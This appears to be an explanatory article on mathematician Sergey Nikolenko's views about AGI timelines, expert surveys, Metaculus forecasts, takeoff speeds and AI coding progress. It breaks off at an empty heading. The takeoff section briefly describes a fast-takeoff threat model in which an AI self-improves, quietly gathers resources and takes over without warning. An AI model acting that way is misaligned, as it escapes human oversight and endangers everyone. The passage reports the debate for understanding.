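# Sergey Nikolenko on when human-level AI will arrive and how fast AI is advancing

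## Who is Sergey Nikolenko, and what did he say about human-level AI around 2018?

Sergey Igorevich Nikolenko is a Russian mathematician and computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data rather than follow hand-written rules. He has spent much of his career at the St Petersburg department of the Steklov Mathematical Institute, and he is the lead author of a widely used Russian textbook on neural networks. From 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention, he wrote long essays on when AI might match people and how fast it is improving.

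AI that matches people is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In his later essays, Nikolenko uses the term for AI at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in the IBM explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, use a stricter definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. They add that researchers have not agreed on what would qualify. The definition affects the predicted arrival date, because a system could reach human level at most tasks years before it does so at the last few.

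In his lectures and talks of 2016 and 2017, Nikolenko barely discussed AGI and gave no date for it. He came closest when he asked an audience in Moscow a question about a quiz game.

### From algebra to neural networks

Nikolenko, a native of Pskov, began as a pure mathematician. According to Harbour.Space's faculty profile, *Sergey Nikolenko*, he specialised in algebra at St Petersburg State University until 2005. He earned his doctorate at the Steklov Institute in 2009 for work on theoretical cryptography and circuit complexity, the study of how many elementary operations a computation needs. Machine learning then became a main interest, though he had already co-written a book on Bayesian networks, a kind of probabilistic model, in 2006.

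Nikolenko's *Curriculum Vitae* lists applied jobs from these years in speech recognition, genome assembly, recommender systems and, at Deloitte, data analysis. In 2017 he became chief research officer of Neuromation, a company that made artificial training data for neural networks, and from 2018 to 2020 he also led a laboratory at Samsung's AI centre in Moscow. He became Head of AI at Synthesis AI, another synthetic-data company, in 2018 according to the CV, or 2019 according to his home page, *Sergey Nikolenko*. The selected papers in the CV range from packet routing to the design of molecules, and none is about forecasting AI.

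### How the networks work

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Speaking in Kharkiv in September 2017, Nikolenko, in *Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2017), described such a network as a composition of functions. Each layer usually takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function σ, so a network of three layers computes something like

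f(x) = σ(W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)))

where x is the input, say the pixels of a photograph, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of numbers, the weights. Training is the search for good weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. An algorithm named backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and the training program then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over a great many examples.

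A large language model is a very large network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. The principle was already standard when Nikolenko, in *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2016), explained it to a workshop in Moscow on 4 June 2016. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given all the words before it:

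p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A network that predicts the next word well can therefore write by picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. GPT-4 uses the same factorisation, with a far larger network and far more training text than the systems Nikolenko was describing.

### What language networks could not do in 2016

The results at the time were mostly comic. Nikolenko showed his Moscow audience a well-known sample from a network that generated text letter by letter: "The meaning of life is the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". He also showed Russian samples made at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how often the network picks unlikely letters. At a low temperature, the text kept returning to the Soviet Union and its dates, and he compared it to Lucky's monologue in *Waiting for Godot*. At a high temperature,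 it turned into invented words, like the experimental verse of the Futurist poet Khlebnikov. At temperatures in between, it almost made sense.

Nikolenko told the workshop that this was only an effect of short-term memory, not "true understanding" (whatever that means). The aside is his own and suggests some impatience with the phrase. He proposed engineering solutions, namely better representations of language and better modelling of sequences, and named no barrier in principle.

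He was also willing to take performance as evidence of understanding. He argued that translation is virtually impossible without deep understanding, so a system that translates well is probably doing something right about understanding too. Researchers can also score a machine translation by comparing it with a human one, and they have large collections of parallel texts to train on.

For that role he preferred question answering, which he considered close to true language understanding. The tests used at the time were very easy for people. In one, the network reads a few facts about which animals fear which others, such as that wolves frighten sheep. It also reads that Gertrude is a sheep, and must say what Gertrude fears. The best systems then were "memory networks", which store the facts they read and look them up when asked a question. They did better because an ordinary network tended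 to lose the context before it reached the question.

Nikolenko then proposed something much harder, the Russian game "What? Where? When?", in which teams of up to six people answer riddling questions. Piter, the publisher of his textbook, describes him as world champion in the game's competitive version in 2015 and 2017. A public database held about 300,000 questions, including some from a Russian game related to the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One of his examples from that related game, under the heading "Black and white", reads roughly: HE constantly changes black for white and back again, while his neighbour is known for constancy in this matter. The answer is presumably the knight in chess, which lands on a square of the other colour at every move, next to the bishop, which always stays on the same colour. A solver has to guess that the subject is chess before knowing about chess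 helps.

He thought the collection would make a great and very challenging test, and he ended the lecture by asking, "How far in the future do you think it is?", followed by a smiley. He didn't give an answer. Even if he had, it would not have been a forecast for AGI, since a machine could win at this game and still fall well short of people at most other work.

In the same lecture, Nikolenko described a family of networks that turn two items, such as a question and an answer or a sentence and its translation, into lists of numbers and learn to bring matching pairs close together. He called it a general architecture that can be trained to do almost anything, provided someone could supply a dataset of correct examples for the task. The same architecture could produce a translator, a search engine or a recommender, but each needed its own training, and none would have had the breadth that "general"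 implies in AGI.

### Data as the bottleneck

In September 2017 Nikolenko spoke in Kharkiv for Neuromation about how computers find objects in pictures. He told the audience that neural networks date from 1943 and had gone through several "winters" and "springs" of neglect and enthusiasm. The basic architectures all existed by the 1980s, he said, but researchers could not train them fast enough or on enough data until about 2007, when new training methods, graphics processors and large datasets began to make this possible.

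He also showed how quickly work on one narrow problem, detecting objects in pictures, could advance once the basic methods existed. An early detector named R-CNN used a separate program to propose regions of a picture and ran its network on each region, which took 47 seconds per image even on a graphics processor. Its successor, Fast R-CNN, ran the main network once for the whole image. Faster R-CNN then replaced the separate program with a small network of its own. Other systems, such as YOLO ("you only look once"), predicted the boxes around objects and their labels in one pass.

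Labelled data was still scarce. ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, had more than ten million pictures, all labelled by hand. Neuromation's first customers were in retail, where the Russian catalogue alone had 170,000 products to recognise. Nikolenko proposed using synthetic data, which meant building a 3D model of each object and rendering pictures of it, with labels generated automatically and exact to the pixel. A network trained on rendered shelves still had to work on real ones, and he reported that the company was solving this problem successfully. He was presenting his employer's product, so his emphasis on data is partly a sales pitch, but it also fits the history he had just told, in which a lack of computing power and data had held the ideas back for decades.

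Nikolenko did not connect this bottleneck with human-level AI when he spoke in Kharkiv. His colleague Andrew Rabinovich, an adviser to Neuromation, did so at around the same time in a company post, *Democratizing Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Rabinovich pointed out that the best networks by then beat people on ImageNet, with about 97% accuracy against 95%. But he warned that such tasks are only very loosely related to general intelligence, decision-making or reasoning, because the networks needed hundreds or thousands of examples of each thing. With only tens of examples, he expected people to do slightly worse and machines to do far worse.

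Nikolenko also gave a podcast interview in these years. Leonard, in *Sergey Nikolenko the Chief Research Officer at Neuromation appears on this episode*, lists the interview's topics as Nikolenko's background, Neuromation's help for AI start-ups, its token sale and the recent crash in the cryptocurrency market. The list does not include general AI.

### The hopes of earlier decades

On 1 September 2017, three weeks before Kharkiv, Nikolenko opened a machine-learning course at St Petersburg State University with a history of AI. In *Введение* ("Introduction", 2017), he described the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, whose organisers asked for ten people and two months to work on machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected significant progress on at least one of these problems that summer. He called their proposal probably the most ambitious grant application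 in the history of computer science.

Under the heading "high hopes", he described the years that followed as a time when success seemed to need just a little more work. The program Logic Theorist re-proved much of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, in places more elegantly than they had. In the 1970s MYCIN, with about 450 hand-written rules, diagnosed blood infections as well as an experienced doctor. By 1986 the computer maker DEC was reportedly saving $10 million a year through AI. The boom ended in the late 1980s, when many companies failed to meet inflated expectations.

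After that, according to Nikolenko, the field turned to machine learning and finding patterns in data, and people no longer talked much about AI in the sense of the three laws of robotics, Isaac Asimov's rules for thinking machines. He gave his students a correspondingly modest definition of learning, in which a program learns if its results on some class of tasks, by some measure, improve with experience. He thought even this definition might be too general.

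In the lecture, Nikolenko described forecasts that had failed and then went on to the course, without estimating when a better forecast might come true. He did not argue that this history calls for caution about AGI, though the lecture may well have left students with some.

### The textbook

A few months later, Nikolenko, Kadurin and Arkhangelskaya published *Глубокое обучение* ("Deep Learning"), a guide to neural networks of about 450 pages. Nikolenko dates the book to 2017 and the publisher dates it to 2018, but readers were posting reviews by 18 December 2017. Because it has three authors, its opinions are not Nikolenko's alone.

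The book's first chapter covers the deep learning revolution, the relation between AI and machine learning, and then the human brain, including a section on the limits of neurobiology and what we really know. The chapter ends with eight pages titled "Блеск и нищета современных нейронных сетей" ("The splendour and misery of modern neural networks"), after the Russian title of a Balzac novel. The last section of the book, four pages long, covers what the authors left out and what will come next.

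These headings show that the authors meant to discuss weaknesses as well as successes. None of them contains a forecast or mentions AGI or human-level AI. The closest is the alternative title of the chapter on the perceptron, the simplest neural network, which is "the embryo of a wise computer". Nearly every chapter has a similar joke attached, so this one isn't evidence of a view on human-level AI.

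The boldest description of the book comes from its publisher, Piter, which compares deep models to a key that turned out to fit every lock at once. Piter credits them with breakthroughs in vision, speech, language and many other typically "human" tasks. It praises what deep learning had already done and makes no prediction. Nikolenko reprints the text on his website, marked as the publisher's.

### Between the textbook and ChatGPT

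Within about a year of the textbook, Nikolenko was working with the direct predecessors of today's language models. His CV lists "Lost in Conversation", a conversational program for a 2018 competition at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The program used the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, and transfer learning, in which a network trained for one purpose is trained further for another. A paper on large-scale transfer learning for text generation followed in 2019.

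The titles of his work from the next few years refer to the future only in general terms. Math-Net.Ru's *Nikolenko, Sergei Igorevich* lists a colloquium talk on 23 March 2021 called "The multimodal world: where we are now and where we are going" (multimodal systems handle several kinds of material, such as text and images, together). There is one explicit prediction from the same year, that the field of synthetic data will grow exponentially "in the near future". It appears in the abstract of his English monograph *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, which Nikolenko reproduces on his website in *Synthetic Data book*.

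## When did he expect human-level AI after GPT-4?

In September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Nikolenko went through several ways of forecasting AGI, but he had doubts about all of them and didn't give a date of his own. He discussed them under the heading "When AGI?" in *Generative AI VII*, an essay on Synthesis AI's blog about what he called the AI spring of 2023.

Nikolenko wrote that year that researchers were seriously considering that the existing approach might lead to AGI with more scale and a few new training tricks. He thought the results in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an early paper on GPT-4, were "eerily good even if cherry-picked". He was less impressed by AutoGPT, an attempt to turn a language model into an independent assistant, and he noticed that the flow of new capabilities had slowed somewhat over the summer.

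### Always thirty years away?

Nikolenko began with AI's record of over-optimistic forecasts. For a long time, he wrote, optimists had said true AGI was about 30 years away whenever they were asked. He thought this was because an AI guru would predict living to see AGI, but only in the distant future.

Surveys of the past decade or so fit this rule only loosely. The earliest is Müller and Bostrom's poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) dates to 2012–13. The research group AI Impacts helped run a larger survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, as described in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey from 2019. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues carried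 out the largest of the five surveys, with 2,778 researchers, in October 2023. All five asked about "high-level" or "human-level" machine intelligence, with varying definitions.

| Survey held | 50% chance by | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | AI Impacts |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | AI Impacts |
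| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | Grace and colleagues |

If the 30-year rule held, the predicted date would move back by a year every year. Instead, it stayed at about 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then moved more than a decade earlier in 2023. The 2019 result is the least comparable, because Zhang and colleagues reworded the definition.

None of these surveys covers the decades before 2012, which Nikolenko may have mainly had in mind. Some early optimists, such as the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, made much bolder predictions than his rule describes.

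### Brains and evolution

Nikolenko first weighed biological anchors, a method from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It estimates how much computation it would take to produce human-level AI by comparing it with what it took for nature to produce us. A forecaster can then extend the trend in available computing power to see when it reaches that amount.

For the comparison, Nikolenko said that a human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which correspond to the weights of a neural network. He said that a person makes about 10²⁴ computations in a lifetime of learning and that evolution needed about 10⁵² to arrive at the human genome, though he offered the evolution figure only as a ballpark. The first two figures are consistent if each synapse performs about one operation a second for 30 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds.

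He called the first figure clearly too low and the last clearly too high, with the truth somewhere in between. But the first is a size and the other two are amounts of computation, so they can't be compared directly. By this count, the brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as GPT-3 had weights (175 billion). That comparison doesn't show how much training a brain-sized network would need.

The other two figures differ by a factor of 10²⁸. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the computation used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, getting from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² would take about 46 years. If the evolution figure is too high, each factor of ten taken off it would shorten that time by about 20 months.

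Nikolenko's main objection was more basic. He asked why the human brain should be relevant at all, and pointed out that birds inspired people to fly but the invention of the aeroplane had nothing to do with how birds evolved. This is a good argument against treating the brain as a design to copy, but a weaker one against using biology to set a rough upper limit on the computation needed, because engineers who can choose their methods ought to need less than blind evolution did. Nikolenko seems to have accepted that last point, since later in the essay he found it hard to believe that AGI would require repeating evolution's work.

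In an October 2026 update, 80,000 Hours said the approach had been popular several years earlier, and estimated that the leading models might be passing the computation needed to train a human brain "around now". It also reported that AI still can't do most jobs. If both statements are right, matching the brain's lifetime of computation isn't enough by itself, which supports Nikolenko's suspicion of the method.

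### Counting failed attempts

His second example was a 2021 model by Tom Davidson built on "semi-informative priors". A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing the detailed evidence. Models of this kind treat the search for AGI as a series of attempts with an unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance.

The simplest calculation of this sort is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose researchers make one attempt a year and nobody has any idea at the start how likely an attempt is to succeed. After n failures,

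chance of success in the next year = 1 / (n + 2)

chance of success within the next k years = k / (n + k + 1)

Counting one failure for each year since the Dartmouth workshop gives n = 67 at the end of 2023. The chance of success is then 1/69, or about 1.4%, in 2024 and 27/95, or about 28%, by the end of 2050. A semi-informative prior replaces the blank starting guess with one that uses a little outside information, such as how often other ambitious research goals have succeeded. The forecaster can also count more attempts in years when researchers put in more effort.

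Nikolenko was unimpressed by the model. He wrote that all one sees inside it is a chain of events along the lines of "we tried to develop AGI and failed, next year we tried twice". His description is fair, but a prior leaves out the details of the technology on purpose. It is a starting point, and a forecaster who thinks GPT-4 is strong evidence can end up with a very different estimate. Nikolenko wanted to know what to believe after GPT-4, and the model was little help with that.

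### Why he fell back on surveys

"In my opinion, all we really have are still expert surveys," Nikolenko wrote. He cited a 2022 survey in which 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences gave a 50% chance of human-level intelligence by 2059. He called this very close to the 2016 survey's date of 2061. AI Impacts instead pointed out that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37 in six years.

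The 2059 date comes from an AI Impacts survey sent to about 4,271 researchers, 17% of whom replied. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so fewer than 738 people answered the one that produced this date. They estimated either the chance of human-level AI by three given years or the years by which that chance would reach three given levels. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves with equal weight and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Nikolenko warned that such medians come from "very wide distributions".

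The surveyed researchers were also predicting when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a harder target than human level. They might well have named an earlier year under Nikolenko's looser definition of AGI, "human-level or stronger".

Changing the question's wording can also move the answer by decades. In 2016, some respondents were asked when machines could fully automate all human labour, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) puts their 50% date 122 years away. This is odd, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) acknowledged that leaving out these answers biased the 2059 figure. Grace and colleagues later reported that the answers to this question in the 2022 survey gave a 50% date of 2164,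 more than a century after the date Nikolenko quoted.

Experts in AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts, notes that the researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. It could arguably do so by 2023. On this evidence, the people Nikolenko trusted most were too pessimistic about near-term progress, the opposite of the error he began with.

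Timing may be the most serious weakness in his choice of survey. The researchers answered between June and August 2022, and ChatGPT appeared that November, so Nikolenko was writing about the AI spring of 2023 using opinions from before it. Grace and colleagues asked the questions again in October 2023, a month after his essay, and the forecast date moved up to 2047.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, calls the forecasts rough estimates. But she argues that, without trustworthy models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to make a decision. Nikolenko fell back on surveys for much the same reason.

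### The review by Wynroe and colleagues

Nikolenko then looked at a 2023 review by Wynroe and colleagues, which collected forecasts from many sources. He read its curves for expert forecasts as giving a better than even chance of AGI by 2050 and about 90% by 2100. The model-based forecasts were more modest, but he discounted them because they averaged in the evolutionary anchors and whole-brain emulation, neither of which he thought necessary.

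Strictly, the review was about transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In his next essay, Nikolenko quoted Cotra's definition, a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, which he calculated as 20–30% a year. Human-level AI could exist for some time before the economy grew that fast, so a date for transformative AI isn't necessarily a date for human-level AI.

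The review also included opinions from outside AI research. Samotsvety (2023), a team of successful forecasters, updated its estimates on 21 January 2023, two months before GPT-4, because the research institute Epoch wanted them for the review. 80,000 Hours gives the team's result as roughly a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, a much earlier timeline than the researchers' survey gave.

Nikolenko wrote that the margins were wide because nobody knows whether reaching AGI just takes more scale and computing power or also requires more conceptual breakthroughs.

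### The Metaculus date

His most recent figure came from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. On 18 September 2023, its median forecast for the first general AI system was 2032. He had also looked in July, when it was November 2032, and thought it was "slowly creeping up".

A single unified system has to meet several conditions to count. Nikolenko listed a two-hour adversarial Turing test, general robotic abilities, and results at or above human level on several general-purpose datasets. In an adversarial Turing test, judges try hard to tell the machine from a person. In a mirror copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the participants can exchange text, images and audio.

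Nikolenko mistakenly introduced the Metaculus forecasters as people who "put their money where their mouths are", and said the conditions were strict because the site handles real bets. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that the site is not a prediction market and that its forecasters don't stake money. They compete for scores and places on a leaderboard, and some tournaments pay cash prizes. The community forecast is the median of individual forecasts, with recent ones counting for more.

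Metaculus still needs the conditions, because it can't score a forecast without a clear outcome. But the 2032 date doesn't have the special authority that Nikolenko gave it. Nobody stood to lose money on it, and forecasters may wait many years to be scored on this question. The site has a good record on nearer events. According to Metaculus, its community forecast beat more than 99% of entrants in one large contest in 2023.

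The choice of forecasters seems to matter more than the lack of money. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI. In 2022, a group of 33 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, gave a median 25% chance that AGI, under the same definition, would arrive by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out and knew less about AI, so they weren't necessarily better judges, but the two groups' forecasts differ widely.

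Nikolenko thought the conditions were as good a working definition of AGI as any. But he could "definitely foresee" a model meeting them all and people still not considering it general, as had happened with many earlier benchmarks. That view has held up well. 80,000 Hours agrees that a model could satisfy the definition and be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition doesn't test long projects or original scientific insight. It also considers the definition too strict in one way, since a system that did all office work superbly would fail it without a capable robot.

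Later progress offers a clearer example of his point. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exhausted the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. AI still could not do most jobs at the time.

### "On the very brink"

At the end of the discussion, Nikolenko wrote that "we hope to see AGI during our lifetimes", but he was "far from sure" that we will. He added that AGI is still hard to define, "even as we may be on the very brink of it".

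He deliberately left this compatible with almost any date from the next few years to the end of the century. He also judged that current forecasts were not very different from those of earlier AI history. The 2059 survey date, 37 years away when the researchers gave it, fits that judgment reasonably well. The Metaculus date does not, because it was only nine years away, and as recently as 2020 the median for the same question was 50 years away. He had just quoted the Metaculus forecast but did not account for it in his summary.

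A month later, in Synthesis AI's *Generative AI VIII*, he sounded more certain. He wrote that he was worried "that humanity is on the verge of creating an entity smarter than ourselves", not about jobs or deepfakes. Read literally, this is a much stronger claim than September's, because he dropped the "may" and was now writing about AI that surpasses people rather than AI that matches them.

The rest of the October essay makes a literal reading of "on the verge" doubtful. Nikolenko wrote of AGI "if and when it happens" and repeated that we had better be ready to face it in our lifetimes. He said at the start that he would present the case for the "doomers" and that nearly everything in the essay was speculation. Right after that phrase, he compared the situation with apes and early hominids, and a few decades are negligible on that timescale.

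In both essays, he wrote that AGI could be close and that nobody knows when it will come. He put the first point more strongly in October, probably because he was arguing that people should prepare. The October essay contains no new forecast or evidence about dates, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind in a month.

### The same forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Grace ran the survey of researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2047 date from the 2023 survey is therefore the latest in the series that Nikolenko used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, still relied on it in April 2026.

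The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent opinions from a different panel, made up of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That wording partly addresses Nikolenko's worry about systems that pass the tests and still don't count as general. The survey's definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

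The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' two numbers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, and the panel and definition differ from those of 2022, but the result is surprisingly close to the 2059 that Nikolenko quoted.

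Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner, though their date has moved both later and earlier. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, with the middle half of the forecast between 2026 and 2038. A year later, 80,000 Hours recorded a median of 2033, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the question shows September 2032 in mid-March 2026. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, other forecasters also moved to later dates during 2025, but everyone it followed who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one.

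By early December 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. That is only about two years earlier than the date Nikolenko read in 2023, but the time remaining has fallen from nine years to less than three and a half.

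## How fast does he think AI is advancing?

Nikolenko thinks AI is advancing very fast, and he says this much more readily than he predicts when AGI will arrive. In March 2025 he expected years of impressive progress even if nobody trained a better base model. In December 2026 he said there was no longer any doubt that humans had ceased to be the means of mathematical proof. He has left open whether AI will go from human level to something far stronger over years or overnight.

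### Waves within waves

In a September 2023 post on Synthesis AI's blog, Nikolenko described three waves of excitement, each inside the one before. Deep learning began to work well in the mid-2000s and spread from speech to images and then to text. Starting in 2017–18, the transformer took over one field after another within deep learning. The latest wave began in spring 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on people's ratings of its answers, a method that led to ChatGPT.

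By these dates, the second wave came roughly a dozen years after the first, and the third about five years after the second. Three starting points picked in hindsight can't establish that progress is accelerating, and Nikolenko didn't use them to argue that it is.

When he remarked that the flow of new capabilities had slowed, he was comparing a couple of quiet months with an extraordinary spring. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, Anthropic released its first Claude model and Google said it would build language models into its office software. By May, Claude could process hundreds of pages at once. He drew no conclusion from the slowdown. A month after the remark, writing about film scripts, he cited a DeepMind paper from April and guessed that it was already out of date.

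### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. The argument that it will be fast goes back to the British mathematician Irving J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine better than people at designing machines. It would design a successor faster than people could, and each successor would design the next one faster still, until the process reached physical limits.

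A made-up example shows how abrupt this could be. Suppose the first such machine needs two years to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An unlimited number of generations would fit into four years, nearly all of them at the end. Nikolenko wrote that progress becomes "infinitely" fast at this point, which is called the technological singularity. But this result depends on each generation taking half as long as the one before. If every generation took two years, perhaps because better designs are harder to find or need new factories and long experiments, the machines would keep improving at a steady pace. Nikolenko didn't discuss this condition. He wrote that most thinkers found a singularity plausible and disagreed about how it would come.

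In the slow version, AI changes the world very noticeably before anyone has a dangerous AGI, and economic growth continues its exponential trend. In the fast version, AI looks like an ordinary technology until some system crosses a threshold and can both pursue its own goals and improve itself. It then improves quickly, quietly gathers resources and takes over without further warning. Nikolenko named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AGI for over a decade, as the main proponent of this view.

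Nikolenko didn't choose between slow and fast takeoff, because he found even the slow one alarming. He understood it to leave "only a couple of years or maybe even several months" between AI visibly transforming society and superhuman AGI arriving. He wrote that fast takeoff might take seconds, but that even a year didn't sound like enough time to prepare unless people started now.

### What tenfold acceleration means

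In his October 2023 essay for Synthesis AI, Nikolenko bases his figure of 20–30% annual growth for transformative AI on Cotra's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Cotra says the world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. Another tenfold rise from today's 2–3% would give Nikolenko's figure.

An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years and grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years.

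| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,304 |
| 1% | 70 | 231 |
| 2% | 35 | 116 |
| 3% | 23 | 78 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 |

Nikolenko wrote that the economy would double "approximately every four years", which is right for 20% growth but too long for 30%. Cotra called the standard very extreme, and Nikolenko noted that it still falls short of a full singularity.

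The table also shows a problem with his account of slow takeoff. He wrote that world output would have "an order of magnitude growth" before dangerous AGI arrived. If he meant that output would grow tenfold, this would take about 9 to 13 years even at 20–30% a year, and people would have far longer than a couple of years to notice. Growing tenfold in two years would require growth of 216% a year. He may have meant that the growth rate would rise tenfold, as in Cotra's definition, which could happen much faster. A warning time of only a couple of years would then be possible, but he gave no argument for it.

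### Why he expected nobody to stop

Nikolenko also asked why people shouldn't stop at GPT-4 or GPT-5, which would already have plenty of uses. He thought stopping there would be a great solution if anyone could enforce it. He said most researchers favoured containing and possibly even stalling AI development until they knew how to make AI share human values.

He doubted that this would happen for two reasons. First, hardware keeps getting cheaper. He wrote that gaming chips were nearly equivalent to industrial-scale clusters of a few years earlier, and argued that nobody could prevent AGI if all it took was a few such chips in a garage. Second, restricting new hardware would require every country to join in, and each would be tempted to defect for an economic or military advantage. He found such an agreement more far-fetched than the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI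 uses the whole planet to make paperclips. He concluded that humanity would in all probability "happily march on".

The garage example is the weakest part of this argument. Chips get cheaper, but the leading developers also use far more of them. 80,000 Hours reported that the computation used for training grows fourfold each year, and at that rate it rises about a thousandfold in five years. A home computer that matches an old cluster is therefore still far behind the newest one. If the first AGI needs an enormous data centre, governments can watch a few large, power-hungry sites instead of policing every garage. They could also have a selfish reason to cooperate, since a country gains nothing by winning a race to an AI it can't control.

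This reply makes a delay look more feasible than Nikolenko allowed. It is less convincing as a case for a permanent halt, because researchers also find ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a system that first needs a data centre may eventually run on much less. It also doesn't remove the problem of rivalry, which seems to be the stronger of his two reasons. He did expect more regulation and hoped for more careful development, but said nobody could know whether it would help.

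### Programming at the end of 2024

Nikolenko's later posts on particular kinds of work show more clearly what he thought models could do. He wrote *LLMs for Programming* for Synthesis AI around the turn of 2025 to answer bloggers who said coding was dead.

Programming is a convenient place to measure progress because a computer can run the code and test it. One common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If a model writes n programs and c of them pass all the tests, then

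pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With 20 programs of which 5 pass, a single random pick succeeds 25% of the time, but five picks include a working program 81% of the time. A user who can test the results therefore gets much more out of the same model just by asking several times.

Nikolenko described larger gains from "agents", systems in which a language model acts, receives the result and tries again. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, GPT-4 alone scored about 68%. The same GPT-4 reached about 96% in AgentCoder, a system in which one copy of the model wrote the program, another designed tests and a simple script ran them.

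These tasks were at the level of easy job-interview questions. SWE-bench was closer to real work. It consisted of 2,294 reported problems from 12 established software projects, and a model had to find and fix each fault in the project's existing code. An agent designed for this solved 12.5% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for the best system that couldn't interact with the code.

Nikolenko gave more weight to the models' progress than to their failures. He wrote of their abilities that "this is as bad as it ever will be". While he was finishing the post, OpenAI's o1 took first place on another coding test with 72.4%. The top score in early December had been 67.2%.

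He expected rapid change in programming. He had no doubt that language models would completely redefine it, and told would-be coders that "maybe it is time to rethink this plan". But he compared the change to programmers' earlier moves from machine code to assembly language and then to languages such as C. He thought people might write specifications and leave the code to AI, and that understanding how computers work would still help them, though less and less often. He allowed that AI might replace programmers entirely, but didn't predict it.

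### Reasoning models and their rivals

The o1 model was a reasoning model, a new kind of model trained to write out intermediate steps and use them before answering. In Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models*, from early 2025, Nikolenko counted these models among the most important advances of 2024. He credited them with significant progress in mathematics and programming, and with opening a new way to scale. Developers could now improve results by giving a model more computation while it answered, as well as by training a larger one.

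OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only in September 2024 and had not explained how it worked, yet other groups were already reproducing its abilities. In the summary on his author page, Nikolenko wrote that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, seemed "a worthy rival even for OpenAI's offerings". This supports his earlier point that a leading company that stopped would soon have had competitors at its level.

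### Can AI do science?

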